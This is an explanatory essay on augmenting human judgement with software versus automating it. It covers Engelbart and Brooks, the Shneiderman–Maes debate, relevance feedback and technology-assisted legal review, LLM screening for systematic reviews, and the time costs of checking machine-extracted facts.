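Meanwhile, several of the people who had built NLS left for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 and 1971, including Bill English, who had led the tests of pointing devices. In 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into four groups and required them to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss themselves and the organisation. Some then turned to EST, a commercial self-improvement course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald interpret the episode as a collective persecution, with Engelbart as the final scapegoat, and rely heavily on a thinly disguised fictional account by Jacques Vallée. Bernstein (2024), in *Bootstrapping*, a review of Bardini's book on Engelbart, calls this use of fiction discomforting but notes that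 the group's extensive electronic records support the story. SRI sold the project to Tymshare in 1977.

Designers at PARC shifted the emphasis to ease of use. They kept the mouse and the ordinary keyboard but dropped the five-key pad, a combination that made no sense to Engelbart. He had wanted people and tools to change together, however much training that took. About twenty years after he invented the mouse, commercial products such as Apple's Macintosh and Microsoft Windows brought it to ordinary buyers. GUIdebook's *Bootstrapping*, a description of Bardini's book, presents this change as a retreat from joint evolution to the less demanding goal of people adapting to supposedly user-friendly machines.

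The retreat had a good reason. Grudin points out that HCI came to focus on people who use computers by choice, and people who are free to stop will not put up with difficult training. Amplification therefore reached far more people than it would have through NLS, but with less of the training that Engelbart thought essential.

### How separate were the two camps?

Much of the evidence blurs Markoff's line between the camps. Bardini and Friedewald write that Engelbart drew on AI as well as cybernetics. His 1962 report treated the steady improvement of language and tools as a kind of "artificial intelligence" that people had been developing for centuries. Notes on *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing* mention that AI was also a hot topic at SRI, where Engelbart worked. According to Bernstein, Engelbart even welcomed the prospect of a singularity,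 a runaway growth of intelligence beyond human control.

Markoff says that McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" to separate his ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and from its founder, Norbert Wiener, whom McCarthy considered a bore. He did not choose it to oppose Engelbart. McCarthy's stated goal, quoted by Grudin, also sounds less hostile to amplification than the legend suggests: treating "the computer as a tool for solving certain classes of problems". It was Wiener who warned that machines might displace people, and he wrote to American labour leaders to tell them so.

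Later AI researchers often took Engelbart's side. Markoff, a reporter, guessed in 2016 that about half of them thought the technology should keep people involved, though this was an impression and not a survey result. He named three who regarded Engelbart as their hero: Eric Horvitz, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber. Cheyer and Gruber helped to create Siri, the voice assistant that Apple bought. Kirkus Reviews' *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) cites Siri as an example of intelligence augmentation, though recognising speech is one of AI's oldest problems. Toyota similarly planned an intelligent car that would act as a guardian angel for a human driver, which takes much of the same research as a car that drives itself. In such cases the two camps disagree about who should do the task, but hardly at all about the technology.

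Terry Winograd became known for his 1970 thesis on computer understanding of language and later moved from AI to HCI. In *Shifting viewpoints*, Winograd (2006) accepts that people often describe the two communities as having opposing views, but he finds a deeper contrast within both, between a rationalistic and a design orientation. Roughly, a rationalistic researcher tries to capture a problem in an explicit model and derive the solution from it, while a design-minded one builds something, watches people use it and revises it. If Winograd is right, an HCI researcher who designs a screen from a formal model of the user has more in common with much of AI than with a colleague who tries out prototypes.

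*Human-Centered AI*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, also traces the rivalry to a disagreement about knowledge, with Aristotle and Leonardo da Vinci representing the two sides. But it uses that disagreement to explain how AI differs from its human-centred alternative, and so restores the division that Winograd had tried to remove.

### Brooks's inequality

The computer scientist Fred Brooks summarized the case for amplification as IA > AI in a 1994 lecture accepting an award named after Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, explains the inequality as meaning that "a machine and a mind can beat a mind-imitating machine working by itself". He offered to bet that when a computer beat the world chess champion, the champion would win a rematch if given a suitable chess tool.

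Brooks compared the two approaches "at any given level of available systems technology", so that technological progress would not undermine his claim. Any advance that improves the machine also improves the person's tool. The person could always match the machine by accepting all its answers, so the two together need never do worse than the machine alone.

This argument assumes that the person knows when to accept the machine's answer. Suppose a machine gets 90 cases out of 100 right, and the person overrules it in 12 of them. If five of those changes fix errors and seven replace right answers with wrong ones, the team gets 88 right. Brooks gave no evidence that people would fix more errors than they introduced. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. If Kasparov had won with the help of a computer, that would have shown only that a person with a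 machine could beat a machine alone at chess at that time.

Brooks also thought the United States had spent too large a share of its public computer science funding on AI, and he was even more concerned that the field had taken the best minds of a generation. He acknowledged its by-products, such as new programming languages, but thought the main results were meagre. For example, rule-based expert systems became extremely hard to maintain once they had about 2,500 to 3,000 rules. He was pleased that AI researchers had started to offer tools like a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor" instead of giant brains. Some of his evidence is out of date, since he cited the poor state of speech and handwriting recognition, both of which are now routine.

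His test of a good tool has lasted better. He considered a tool successful only if the senior scientists who worked with his laboratory used it for their own research. Doctoral students, he said, would use any crummy tool that moved their theses along. Routine support for these collaborations took about a quarter of his teams' professional effort. The collaborations also produced at least one measured gain, when chemists using a device that let them feel the forces between molecules could fit the molecules together up to twice as fast.

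### Direct manipulation or software agents?

In 1997 Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. The organisers of the second, CHI 97, announced the debate as a contest between direct manipulation and intelligent software agents. Shneiderman had coined "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small, reversible steps and see the results at once. Maes used "agent" for a program that learns a user's habits and interests and then acts for the user without waiting for instructions.

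In the published excerpts of *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Shneiderman and Maes each began with examples. Shneiderman showed a display of 1,500 films as coloured dots, plotted by year and popularity. Users moved sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong kind, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 remained. He then showed 4,700 records of young offenders, plotted by age and by how many days officials had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, but many decisions had taken far longer. The display also contained lines that his team first took for a bug, but that turned out to be groups of young people whom the police had brought in on the same day in the same county, all for possessing drugs. Shneiderman said that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything an eye could notice in a tenth of a second.

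Maes described an agent that would sell a second-hand CD. The owner might tell it to ask for $12, accept as little as $9 and take up to two months, and the agent would then bargain with other people's agents. Few people would spend an afternoon to earn ten dollars, and Maes thought that much of life online would soon involve tasks that were similarly not worth their time. Computers had once held only what their owners put there, but the web was huge, disorganised and constantly changing, and most of its users had no training. Agents would let them delegate work, as people with too much to do have always done.

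She accepted the common objection that agents make their users ignorant. If she never fixed her own car, she would never learn about cars, but she could call a mechanic and learn something else instead. This is an argument for automating some tasks completely so that a person has more time for others. It is compatible with amplification as long as the person does not need to understand the delegated tasks. Analysing the young offenders' records was a task that a person did need to understand, because nobody knew beforehand that there was anything to look for.

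Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He thought people would take responsibility for results only if they could predict and control what the machine did, and that an agent with a face or a personality would make them less likely to do so. Maes had suggested that he already relied on an agent, his autofocus camera. During the debate a colleague took pictures with that camera, and nearly all of them were unusable because it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame and the colleague had pointed it at the stage in general. Shneiderman thought that he, the colleague and the manufacturer each deserved part of the blame. But autofocus fails mainly for people who don't know how it chooses what to focus on, which helps explain why people like it.

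By the end of their debate, Shneiderman and Maes had moved closer together. Maes called the approaches complementary, since an agent's user still needs a good interface, and suggested adding an agent to Shneiderman's film display to highlight films the user might like. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", that programs might usefully adapt below the surface as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes thought much of their remaining disagreement came from their examples, since he designed for professionals with well-organised data and she designed for untrained people on the web. Horvitz later proposed principles for combining the two approaches in one system.

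Shneiderman said that talking to computers in ordinary language had not been a success, and he did not expect speech to become a generally usable tool. He was wrong about conversation. More than a billion people now use AI, and much of that use is conversational. Markoff (2024) thinks AI and amplification begin to merge when natural language becomes an interface.

### Outsourcing thought or changing it

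Maes's agents take over work from the user, while Shneiderman's displays help the user see. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) make a related distinction between outsourcing thought to a machine and changing how people think. Someone who asks a computer for the best move in a game is outsourcing. A graph, by contrast, is a "cognitive technology" that people learn to think with, even without one in front of them. Carter and Nielsen argue that AI can help invent more such technologies.

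They built a tool for designing typefaces to show how. An image of one letter, 64 pixels by 64, takes 4,096 numbers to describe, but they used a neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, that can produce a complete letter from 40. To find what makes a font bold, the tool averages those 40 numbers over several bold fonts and subtracts the average for several fonts that are not bold. The result, b, is a direction in which fonts become bolder. If z is the list of 40 numbers for a new font, a bolder version is z + s × b, where the user sets the amount s with a slider. Users can make sliders for other qualities by picking example fonts.

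As well as thickening the lines, the network lowers the crossbar of a capital A to keep the enclosed space open. Professional designers do the same to keep the letter legible, but nobody programmed that rule. The network also makes mistakes, such as leaving the tail off the letter Q. A similar tool for faces made people look more feminine when the user asked for a smile, because women smiled more often than men in its training pictures.

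Carter and Nielsen hope that users of such tools will begin to think in terms of the new operations, as experienced Photoshop users think in layers. They did not test this, and they admit that such success is subjective and hard to measure. A user who drags the slider until the letter looks right may learn nothing about why the crossbar moved. But they also argue that amplification could be worthwhile for how it changes people's thinking, even if machines overtook people at everything. People still enjoy learning chess and gain something from it, although machines play better.

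Jeffrey Heer, who designs data-analysis software, made a more practical case in *Agency plus Automation* (2019). He described systems for cleaning data, exploring it and translating text, in which a program predicts what the user may want to do next and suggests it. The user can accept, change or ignore the suggestion. Heer's systems and the font tool both use AI, and neither fits Markoff's division into camps.

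### Control on paper and control at work

Shneiderman (2020) also rejected the choice between camps, proposing that a design can combine high automation with high human control. San Martín and Trekker (2026), in *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography*, accept his principle but apply it to each small step of dictionary-making. To define a word, for instance, the lexicographer might choose the intended readers and the texts to use as evidence, and a language model might write a draft. The lexicographer would then revise it, with a program searching the evidence again where needed, and make the final decision. They predict that this will beat both manual work and full automation "under the right circumstances", but this is not a measured result.

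Their main addition concerns the workplace. Translators have worked with machine translation for over a decade, and organisations have often imposed it on them to save money, leaving them with less say over their work. San Martín and Trekker warn that lexicographers could likewise become "mere validators of machine-generated output" and lose their skills. Shneiderman's two axes describe a system's design, so they don't cover this problem. Two publishers could install identical software, and the lexicographers would have much more control at the one that let them decide how to use it.

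San Martín and Trekker are less convincing about evidence. They want researchers to test AI systems on dictionary work, partly so that lexicographers can defend their role by pointing to what the systems cannot do. But the tests might show that a system does some of the work as well as an expert, and keeping a person in charge of that part would then need a justification other than performance.

### "Augmented intelligence" as a selling point

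In 2011 IBM's Watson computer beat two former champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* without any human help. Five years later IBM told the White House's science office that it preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it wanted its systems to extend human expertise, not replicate human intelligence. The new term kept the initials AI. Consultants also adopted it. A Deloitte essay on augmented intelligence and collaboration between people and computers describes as background Watson's victory and the programs that beat people at games of skill, all cases of machines winning by themselves.

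Engelbart used augmentation to mean that a trained person with better tools would understand more, a claim that could in principle be proved false. As a business label, it mostly describes the seller's intentions. It sets no standard for what users must be able to see or change, or for judging whether their judgement has improved. It does not guarantee their jobs either, since, as Markoff points out, a technology that extends what one person can do also means that fewer people are needed. A company could apply the label "augmented intelligence" to the program that gives the investigator a finished payments table, on the grounds that a person will read the table.

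## How can software find the relevant documents and leave the verdict to people?

Before the investigator can judge a payment, someone has to find the document that mentions it. The obvious tool is a search box, which returns every document containing the words a person types. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested how well this worked for lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit.

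The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into searches. The lawyers read the results and could ask for new searches as often as they liked. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

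For 40 of the requests, Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to hold more of them, and the lawyers judged the samples without knowing where they came from. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20%. The 20% was an upper limit, because the parts that nobody sampled could have held more relevant documents.

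The searches failed because people write about the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but employees who might be to blame had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The searchers knew one technical system as "trap correction", but it appeared elsewhere as "wire warp", "shunt correction system", "Roman circle method" and "air truck". Blair and Maron spent more than 40 hours tracing these names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

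Searchers also lose relevant documents when they add words to shorten a long list of results. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of thinking of any given word, and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. If these chances are independent, a search that requires five words finds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents. Words on one subject tend to occur together, so the real loss is probably smaller.

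The lawyers were much better at recognising relevant documents than at predicting their wording. When Blair and Maron showed them some documents more than once, the lawyers gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts.

### Searching with the reader's verdicts

Relevance feedback, a technique from the 1960s, uses that ability. A person marks a few documents as relevant or not, and a program works out which words distinguish the two groups and ranks the unread documents accordingly. The person reads and marks the documents at the top of the list, the program ranks the rest again, and the cycle repeats.

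A simple version weights each word by the share of relevant documents that contain it minus the share of irrelevant documents that do. Suppose the investigator searches for "payment", reads ten results and marks four as relevant. "Consultancy" appears in three of those four and in none of the other six, so its weight is 0.75. "Retainer" appears in two of the four and none of the six, so it gets 0.5. "Canteen" appears in none of the four and three of the six, so it gets −0.5. "Payment" appears in all ten, so its weight is zero.

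A document's score is the sum of its words' weights. An unread letter about a consultancy retainer now scores 1.25 and goes to the top of the list. It never uses the word "payment", so the original search could not have found it. Once the investigator marks the letter as relevant, its other words gain weight and may lead to further documents.

Salton (1986), a pioneer of text retrieval, replied to Blair and Maron that searchers could have raised recall by accepting lower precision, for instance by adding synonyms or ranking documents by weighted words. Relevance feedback only partly solves the vocabulary problem, because it could find a memo on the "Roman circle method" only if the memo shared enough other words with a document the reader had already marked.

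### Document review in lawsuits

In American lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents that the other side properly requests. Lawyers can use software to help find these documents, a practice they call technology-assisted review. In 2011 Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, published an influential comparison of this approach with having people read every document.

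They used results from TREC, a series of text-search contests organised by the US standards institute NIST. The collection contained 836,165 e-mails and attachments from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and the mock requests covered subjects such as shredding and fantasy football. The company H5 answered one request with large numbers of very precise searches. Cormack's team answered four with keyword searches followed by relevance feedback. On average, the teams' reviewers read 1.9% of the collection for each request. Law students and professional reviewers separately judged samples of the documents by hand, and a senior lawyer settled any judgement a competing team appealed.

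| Average over five requests | Software and people | People reading by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Precision | 84.7% | 31.7% |
| F1 | 80.0% | 36.0% |

The difference in recall could be due to chance, but the differences in precision and F1 almost certainly are not. The comparison favours the teams in some ways, because it covers only two of the contestants, one of them Cormack's, and the senior lawyer reconsidered only marks that contestants had challenged. Reading by hand did just as well on the football request.

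The mistakes in the manual review were often simple. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had missed and classed 65% of the misses as inarguable errors. In one e-mail, an employee wrote that he would be shredding until 11 a.m., and the reviewer marked it as irrelevant to a request about shredding documents. Cormack's team also worked quickly, judging about 20 documents a minute during relevance feedback.

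Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck cited Grossman and Cormack's study in a 2012 opinion, which is reproduced in their *Selected Court Citations*. He wrote that a review method should aim for higher recall and precision than the alternatives, at a cost proportionate to the value of the case.

### Which documents should the person read?

By then companies were selling several kinds of technology-assisted review, which differed mainly in how they chose the documents that people marked. In 2014 Cormack and Grossman, in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, compared three:

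- In passive learning, people mark a random sample, the program learns from it and ranks the rest, and people read down the ranking.
- In uncertainty-based active learning, the program asks people to mark the documents it is least sure about. When it seems to have learned enough, training stops and people read down the final ranking.
- In continuous active learning, people always read the documents that the program rates most likely to be relevant, and it learns from every verdict until the review ends.

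All three used the same learning program, which described a document by its overlapping four-character fragments. This method also tolerates some spelling mistakes. "Correspondance", one of the misspellings that made Blair and Maron's searchers miss documents, shares seven of its eleven fragments with the correct spelling.

Cormack and Grossman tested the methods on eight tasks, four from the Enron contest and four from real legal matters. A simulated reviewer repeated earlier reviewers' verdicts, including their mistakes. Continuous learning started with 1,000 documents from a keyword search, then added the 1,000 top-ranked unread documents in each round. The table shows how many documents, in thousands, the reviewer had to read to reach 75% recall.

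| Task | Relevant documents | Continuous | Uncertainty-based, ideal stop | Passive, ideal stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 2,454 | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| An accounting standard | 9,514 | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| Financial forecasts | 1,826 | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| Football | 8,850 | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| Legal matter A | 4,001 | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter B | 6,236 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Legal matter C | 1,170 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
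| Legal matter D | 15,926 | 18 | 18 | 37 |

Overall, passive learning needed nearly five times as much reading as continuous learning. It trains on random samples, which contain few relevant documents when these are rare, so the program has little to learn from. For the financial forecasts, a random starting sample of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones. The reviewer had to read 637,000 documents when continuous learning started from that sample, compared with 6,000 when it started from a keyword search.

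The results for uncertainty-based learning are almost as good, but they are calculated as if someone knew exactly when to stop training. In legal matter A, a team that stopped after 2,000 training documents would have had to read 210,000 documents in all, compared with 42,000 if it stopped after 5,000 and 12,000 if it stopped after 8,000. A real team would not know which of these totals to expect.

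Some lawyers defended random samples because a search chosen by a person might bias the program towards familiar kinds of document. Cormack and Grossman replied that random samples have blind spots too. If 1,000 of 100,000 spreadsheets are relevant, a sample containing 100 spreadsheets may well include no relevant ones, and the program could learn to treat spreadsheets as irrelevant. They doubted that a bias would persist through continuous learning, but did not test this directly. The simulation may also have slightly favoured their method, because the Enron verdicts came from Cormack's earlier review, which had used the same kind of loop.

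Continuous learning also suits reviewers better, because they see the strongest documents first and can use them to plan the case. In uncertainty-based learning, they spend the training phase on borderline documents, which mainly help train the program. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, later reduced what a reviewer must supply at the start to a short query, a description of the topic or one relevant document.

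### When to stop

With continuous learning, people don't have to decide when to stop training the software, but they still have to decide when to stop reading. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant, and reading the 10,000 top-ranked documents finds 800 of them. Recall is 80%, but the readers can't know that, because they don't know how many relevant documents remain among the 90,000 they haven't read.

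They could read a random sample of 1,500 from the unread pile. On average it would contain 1,500 × 200 / 90,000, or about 3.3 relevant documents. Each one found in the sample stands for 60 in the pile, so the estimate of recall depends heavily on luck:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 60 | 93% |
| 3 | 180 | 82% |
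| 6 | 360 | 69% |

About one sample in 28 would contain no relevant documents, which would suggest that the review had found everything. If a sample contained three, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37 to 525 missed documents, or recall between 60% and 96%. The readers would need a sample of roughly 15,000 to estimate recall to within about five percentage points, more than they read in the review itself. Blair and Maron faced the same difficulty because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most of their requests, so they sampled only the promising parts of the collection.

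Readers can also track how quickly they are finding relevant documents. If the last 1,000 contained only five, finding the next one will probably mean reading at least 200 more. This rate shows whether it is worth continuing, but not how many relevant documents are still missing. American courts consider a similar question, since their rules limit searches whose burden outweighs the likely benefit. Statisticians have proposed formal stopping rules that balance extra reading against the risk of missing documents, but *PARIS* (2026), a paper on automating research reviews, still describes when to stop as a central question.

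A poorly chosen rule can make a failed review look successful. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an agreement that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* made in July 2026 and a California judge entered as an order. It requires each side to disclose its AI prompts and to sample the documents that the AI excluded, with a margin of error of two percentage points. The parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant. In the example above, only 1% of the whole collection is relevant, so a review that found no relevant documents would pass. The parties agreed to these terms voluntarily. Kelly Twigger, who discusses such cases on a podcast, points out that the federal rules did not require them.

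### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. Researchers search databases broadly, then screen thousands of titles and abstracts against fixed criteria, usually with two people working independently. They read the remaining papers in full and extract data from those that qualify. Programs such as ASReview use active learning during screening so that reviewers can start with the records most likely to be relevant.

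Large language models changed this because they can apply written criteria without first learning from a reviewer's verdicts. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that a system called otto-SR had a sensitivity, or recall, of 96.7%, against 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers. Its specificity, the share of irrelevant records it correctly rejected, was 97.9%, against 98.1% for people. The system also reproduced and updated 12 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It processed 146,276 citations in two days, which the developers equated with about 12 years of one person's work. In the typical review it wrongly excluded no studies.

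Even a screener with high specificity includes many irrelevant studies when relevant ones are rare. Among 10,000 records with 100 relevant ones, otto-SR's rates would give about 97 correct inclusions and 208 wrong ones, while the human pairs' rates would give about 82 and 188. Someone still has to remove the wrong ones, but reading otto-SR's 305 papers is far less work than screening 10,000 records.

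Other results vary widely. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, three models screened records for five reviews and found between 77% and 100% of the eligible studies, while cutting the reading by 62% to 99%. One of the reviews had only 20 eligible studies, so a single miss would lower the share found by five percentage points. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) tested a model trained for one review. It would have spared people from reading 86% of the irrelevant studies but missed nearly 9% of the relevant ones.

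Newer models do not always screen papers much better. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) tested eight newer models on an existing benchmark. The average score rose only from 0.347 to 0.365, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Scores differed more between reviews than between models, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the criteria or the subject. *PARIS* cites a test of 18 models whose results also depended strongly on the wording of the criteria.

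The result also depends on which of the reviewers' decisions counts as correct. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. The model kept every study that the reviewers included in the end. But when it was measured against the records they had kept after reading only titles and abstracts, its sensitivity was as low as 58% in one set of records. The reviewers later rejected many of the records it missed.

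Some teams now use a second model in place of a second reader. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), two models screened the records without seeing each other's answers, and people settled disagreements. People judged 303 records and kept 80 of them, while another 802 went through automatically. If both models wrongly reject a record, nobody looks at it. Two models may well make the same mistake, since models can agree closely with each other and much less with people.

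*Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint guidance of Cochrane and three other review organisations. The organisations want people to remain responsible and to oversee any AI, and they want its use fully reported wherever it makes or suggests judgements.

That oversight can lower or raise the share of relevant studies found, depending on how people exercise it. Suppose otto-SR selects the studies and a human pair can veto any of them. If the two make their mistakes independently, together they find about 79% of the relevant studies (0.967 × 0.817), which is worse than either alone. If people check the system's rejections and can add to its list, recall could rise above 99%, but they would have to screen nearly everything again. Checking a sample of the rejections takes less work but brings back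 the sampling problem.

### When the model makes the final call

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave shows the effect of a human veto in practice. It compared two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. In one, a 24-person team worked with active learning software. In the other, a language model called Relativity aiR labelled every document. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant ones. The team had found 47 of these (64%) and the model had found 64 (88%). Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, predicted that vendors would put the figures on their slides within the week.

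Cormack and Grossman (*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, 2026) objected that the two methods had been doing different tasks, because the junior reviewers had the final say over what the active learning software found, but nobody could overrule the GenAI model. When Cormack and Grossman applied the reviewers' verdicts to the model's selections as well, its recall fell from 88% to 59.5%, slightly below the 64% that the reviewers and software had reached together. Without the reviewers' final say, the active learning software reached 97% recall, though only after people had marked 34,409 documents.

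The reviewers and the expert understood relevance differently, so the reviewers were not necessarily careless. Of the documents that either the expert or the junior reviewers marked as relevant, both marked only 32%. Cormack and Grossman cite other studies in which professional reviewers agreed even less, and one in which an expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself 60% to 81% of the time. Recall "according to the expert" therefore partly measures how closely a method's results match one person's interpretation of relevance.

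Cormack and Grossman also trained an older kind of classifier on only 2,000 of the junior reviewers' verdicts. It performed about as well as the language model and agreed with the expert slightly more often than the junior reviewers did. Cormack and Grossman have a stake in the result, having spent over a decade developing such methods, and the comparison covers a single case. But it suggests that a modest amount of human judgement can produce good results if a program applies it consistently.

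At the start of 2026, the law firm Winston & Strawn could find no ruling that it was reasonable to let generative AI decide which documents were relevant (*Guardrails Before Greenlights*, 2026). That changed on 30 June, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*. LinkedIn was using Relativity aiR to make the final decisions while its lawyers checked samples, according to HaystackID's *Search, Forward with AI*. The plaintiffs did not contest this use of AI, but they wanted more information about the process and an audit of it. The judge treated the tool as a form of technology-assisted review and refused their requests. The order does not bind other courts, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR*.

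By the definition used here, LinkedIn's process is close to full automation, since people judge only samples of the model's decisions. The judge would not order an audit unless the plaintiffs could point to a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced, and the size of the collection, 204,444 documents, was not enough. Such a deficiency was hard to identify from the outside because, like the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, the plaintiffs could see the documents the search had found but not the ones it had missed.

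## What is gained when a program proposes facts and a person checks them?

Once the investigator has the documents that mention payments, someone still has to enter the payments in a table. A program can propose the rows and show each one beside its source passage. The investigator then accepts the rows that match, corrects a row that gives an amount in dollars when the passage gives it in euros, and rejects a row if the passage only discusses a payment that never happened.

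### When checking is quicker than working by hand

Whether this saves time depends partly on the verification cost, the time a person spends checking one output. Call it c. Let p be the program's precision, r the extra time it takes to repair a wrong row, and m the time it takes to produce a row by hand. A share 1 − p of the rows needs repair, so the average row takes c + (1 − p)r, and the program saves time if

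c + (1 − p)r < m.

Suppose that checking a proposed row takes one minute, repairing a wrong one takes five, and writing one by hand takes four. If p is the program's precision, the fraction of its rows that are correct, the average row takes 1 + 5(1 − p) minutes. This is less than four minutes when precision exceeds 40%, so a program that is wrong more often than right can be worth using. At 80% precision the average row takes two minutes, half the manual time.

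The time it takes to check a proposed fact can matter more than the program's precision. If the program gave no source passage and the investigator needed three minutes to find it, precision would have to exceed 80% for the program to save time. If finding it took four minutes, even a perfectly precise program would save no time.

The inequality assumes that the checker notices every wrong row, and it counts only the rows that the program proposed. Checking those rows cannot recover payments that the program missed. Searching the documents for the missing payments can use up much of the time saved if most of the four minutes per row was spent reading.

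In *Assisted Curation*, Alex, Grover and colleagues (2008) measured how much work a program saved curators, specialists who read biology papers and enter the findings in a database. The curators recorded which proteins interact. The program marked the protein names in each paper and suggested interactions, but the curators still had the whole paper on screen. Four curators worked on four papers, and none saw the same paper twice.

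| Help given | Records entered | Average time per record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 | 312 seconds |
| The program's suggestions | 141 | 243 seconds |
| Annotations by human experts | 170 | 205 seconds |

The experts' annotations simulated the output of a perfect program, yet they cut the curators' time by only about a third. The curators probably spent much of the remaining time reading the paper and deciding what to record, which they would still have to do with better suggestions.

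These averages are uncertain because the standard deviation of the time per record without help was larger than the mean. Nobody had yet checked whether the extra records belonged in the database. The curators were not convinced that the help made them faster. In a follow-up test, one curator worked 28% faster with some of the program's marks removed, but much preferred to see them all. Alex and colleagues concluded that time alone does not measure how useful such help is, and warned that users may reject a tool they dislike even if it speeds them up.

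### Reading excerpts instead of documents

A person can save more time by not reading whole documents. *Optimising Human–Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents* (Butcher, Zilka and colleagues, 2024) compares the options for researchers who study criminal justice. A person can read everything, perhaps with a search box. A program can mark up the text for the person to correct, as in the curation experiments. It can instead propose answers and show only the relevant excerpts, and the person can validate all the answers or just the doubtful ones. Or a person can label a few examples at the start and leave the rest to the program, which is close to full automation. The less a person reads, the more time they save and the less distressing material they see, but the more they depend on what the program has found.

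Butcher and colleagues built a tool that shows proposed answers alongside excerpts from the text. For a question such as whether a murder victim was vulnerable, five programs each look for a relevant passage and suggest an answer. The programs range from a keyword search to neural networks trained to answer questions. The tool ranks the suggestions, giving more weight to programs that tend to agree with the others. If an excerpt is not enough, the user can open a longer stretch of text.

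They tested it on judges' remarks from 20 British murder cases, some as long as 14,000 words, and on online chats between adults later convicted of grooming offences and adult decoys who posed as children. The task in the chats was to spot ten kinds of predatory behaviour. A forensic psychologist had earlier spent more than 600 hours annotating 24 of these chats by hand.

| Method | Recall, murder cases | Recall, chats |
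|---|---|---|
| Automatic extraction | 46% | 58% |
| Person checks one candidate from each program | 56% | 33% |
| Person checks up to three candidates from each | 78% | 75% |

When a person checked the candidates, precision was about as high as in manual work, however many the programs offered. Without checking, precision was below 50% for four of the 13 facts in the murder cases and three of the ten behaviours in the chats. Checking one candidate per program took 102 seconds per murder case, regardless of document length. For documents over 4,000 words, this was about ten times faster than manual work. Checking three candidates per program took 227 seconds. For the chats, the tool cut the time by a factor of about 20.

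That speed came with lower recall. With one candidate per program, the person checking the chats found less than the automatic method did, because they saw only the behaviour that the programs had picked out. Offering three candidates more than doubled recall.

The people who checked the answers also wrote the study, so they knew the tool and wanted it to work. Butcher and colleagues reply that the speed-up is larger than any difference in reading speed could explain. The automatic method they compared against is also older than the language models that now extract data, so the comparison is little help in judging how well a machine can do alone today.

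### Linking each fact to its source

Excerpts are a form of provenance, the link from an extracted fact to the passage it came from. Megagon Labs' *Supporting Humans in the Information Extraction Loop* draws on interviews with people who had worked on ten of the company's extraction projects. Existing tools did not retrieve the source of an extraction automatically, and one participant found it very tedious to "get an extraction, go back and see where it came from". Users also had to keep their own records of which version of a program had produced which results, often in separate spreadsheets and notebooks.

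*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. Journalists in California are building a database of police use of force from more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. A language model can extract the name of the officer involved from a 35-page file, but the journalists often read the whole file to be sure the name is right. An engineer on the project wrote a keyword search that cut the reading time to a seventh, though it missed some relevant passages and returned many irrelevant ones.

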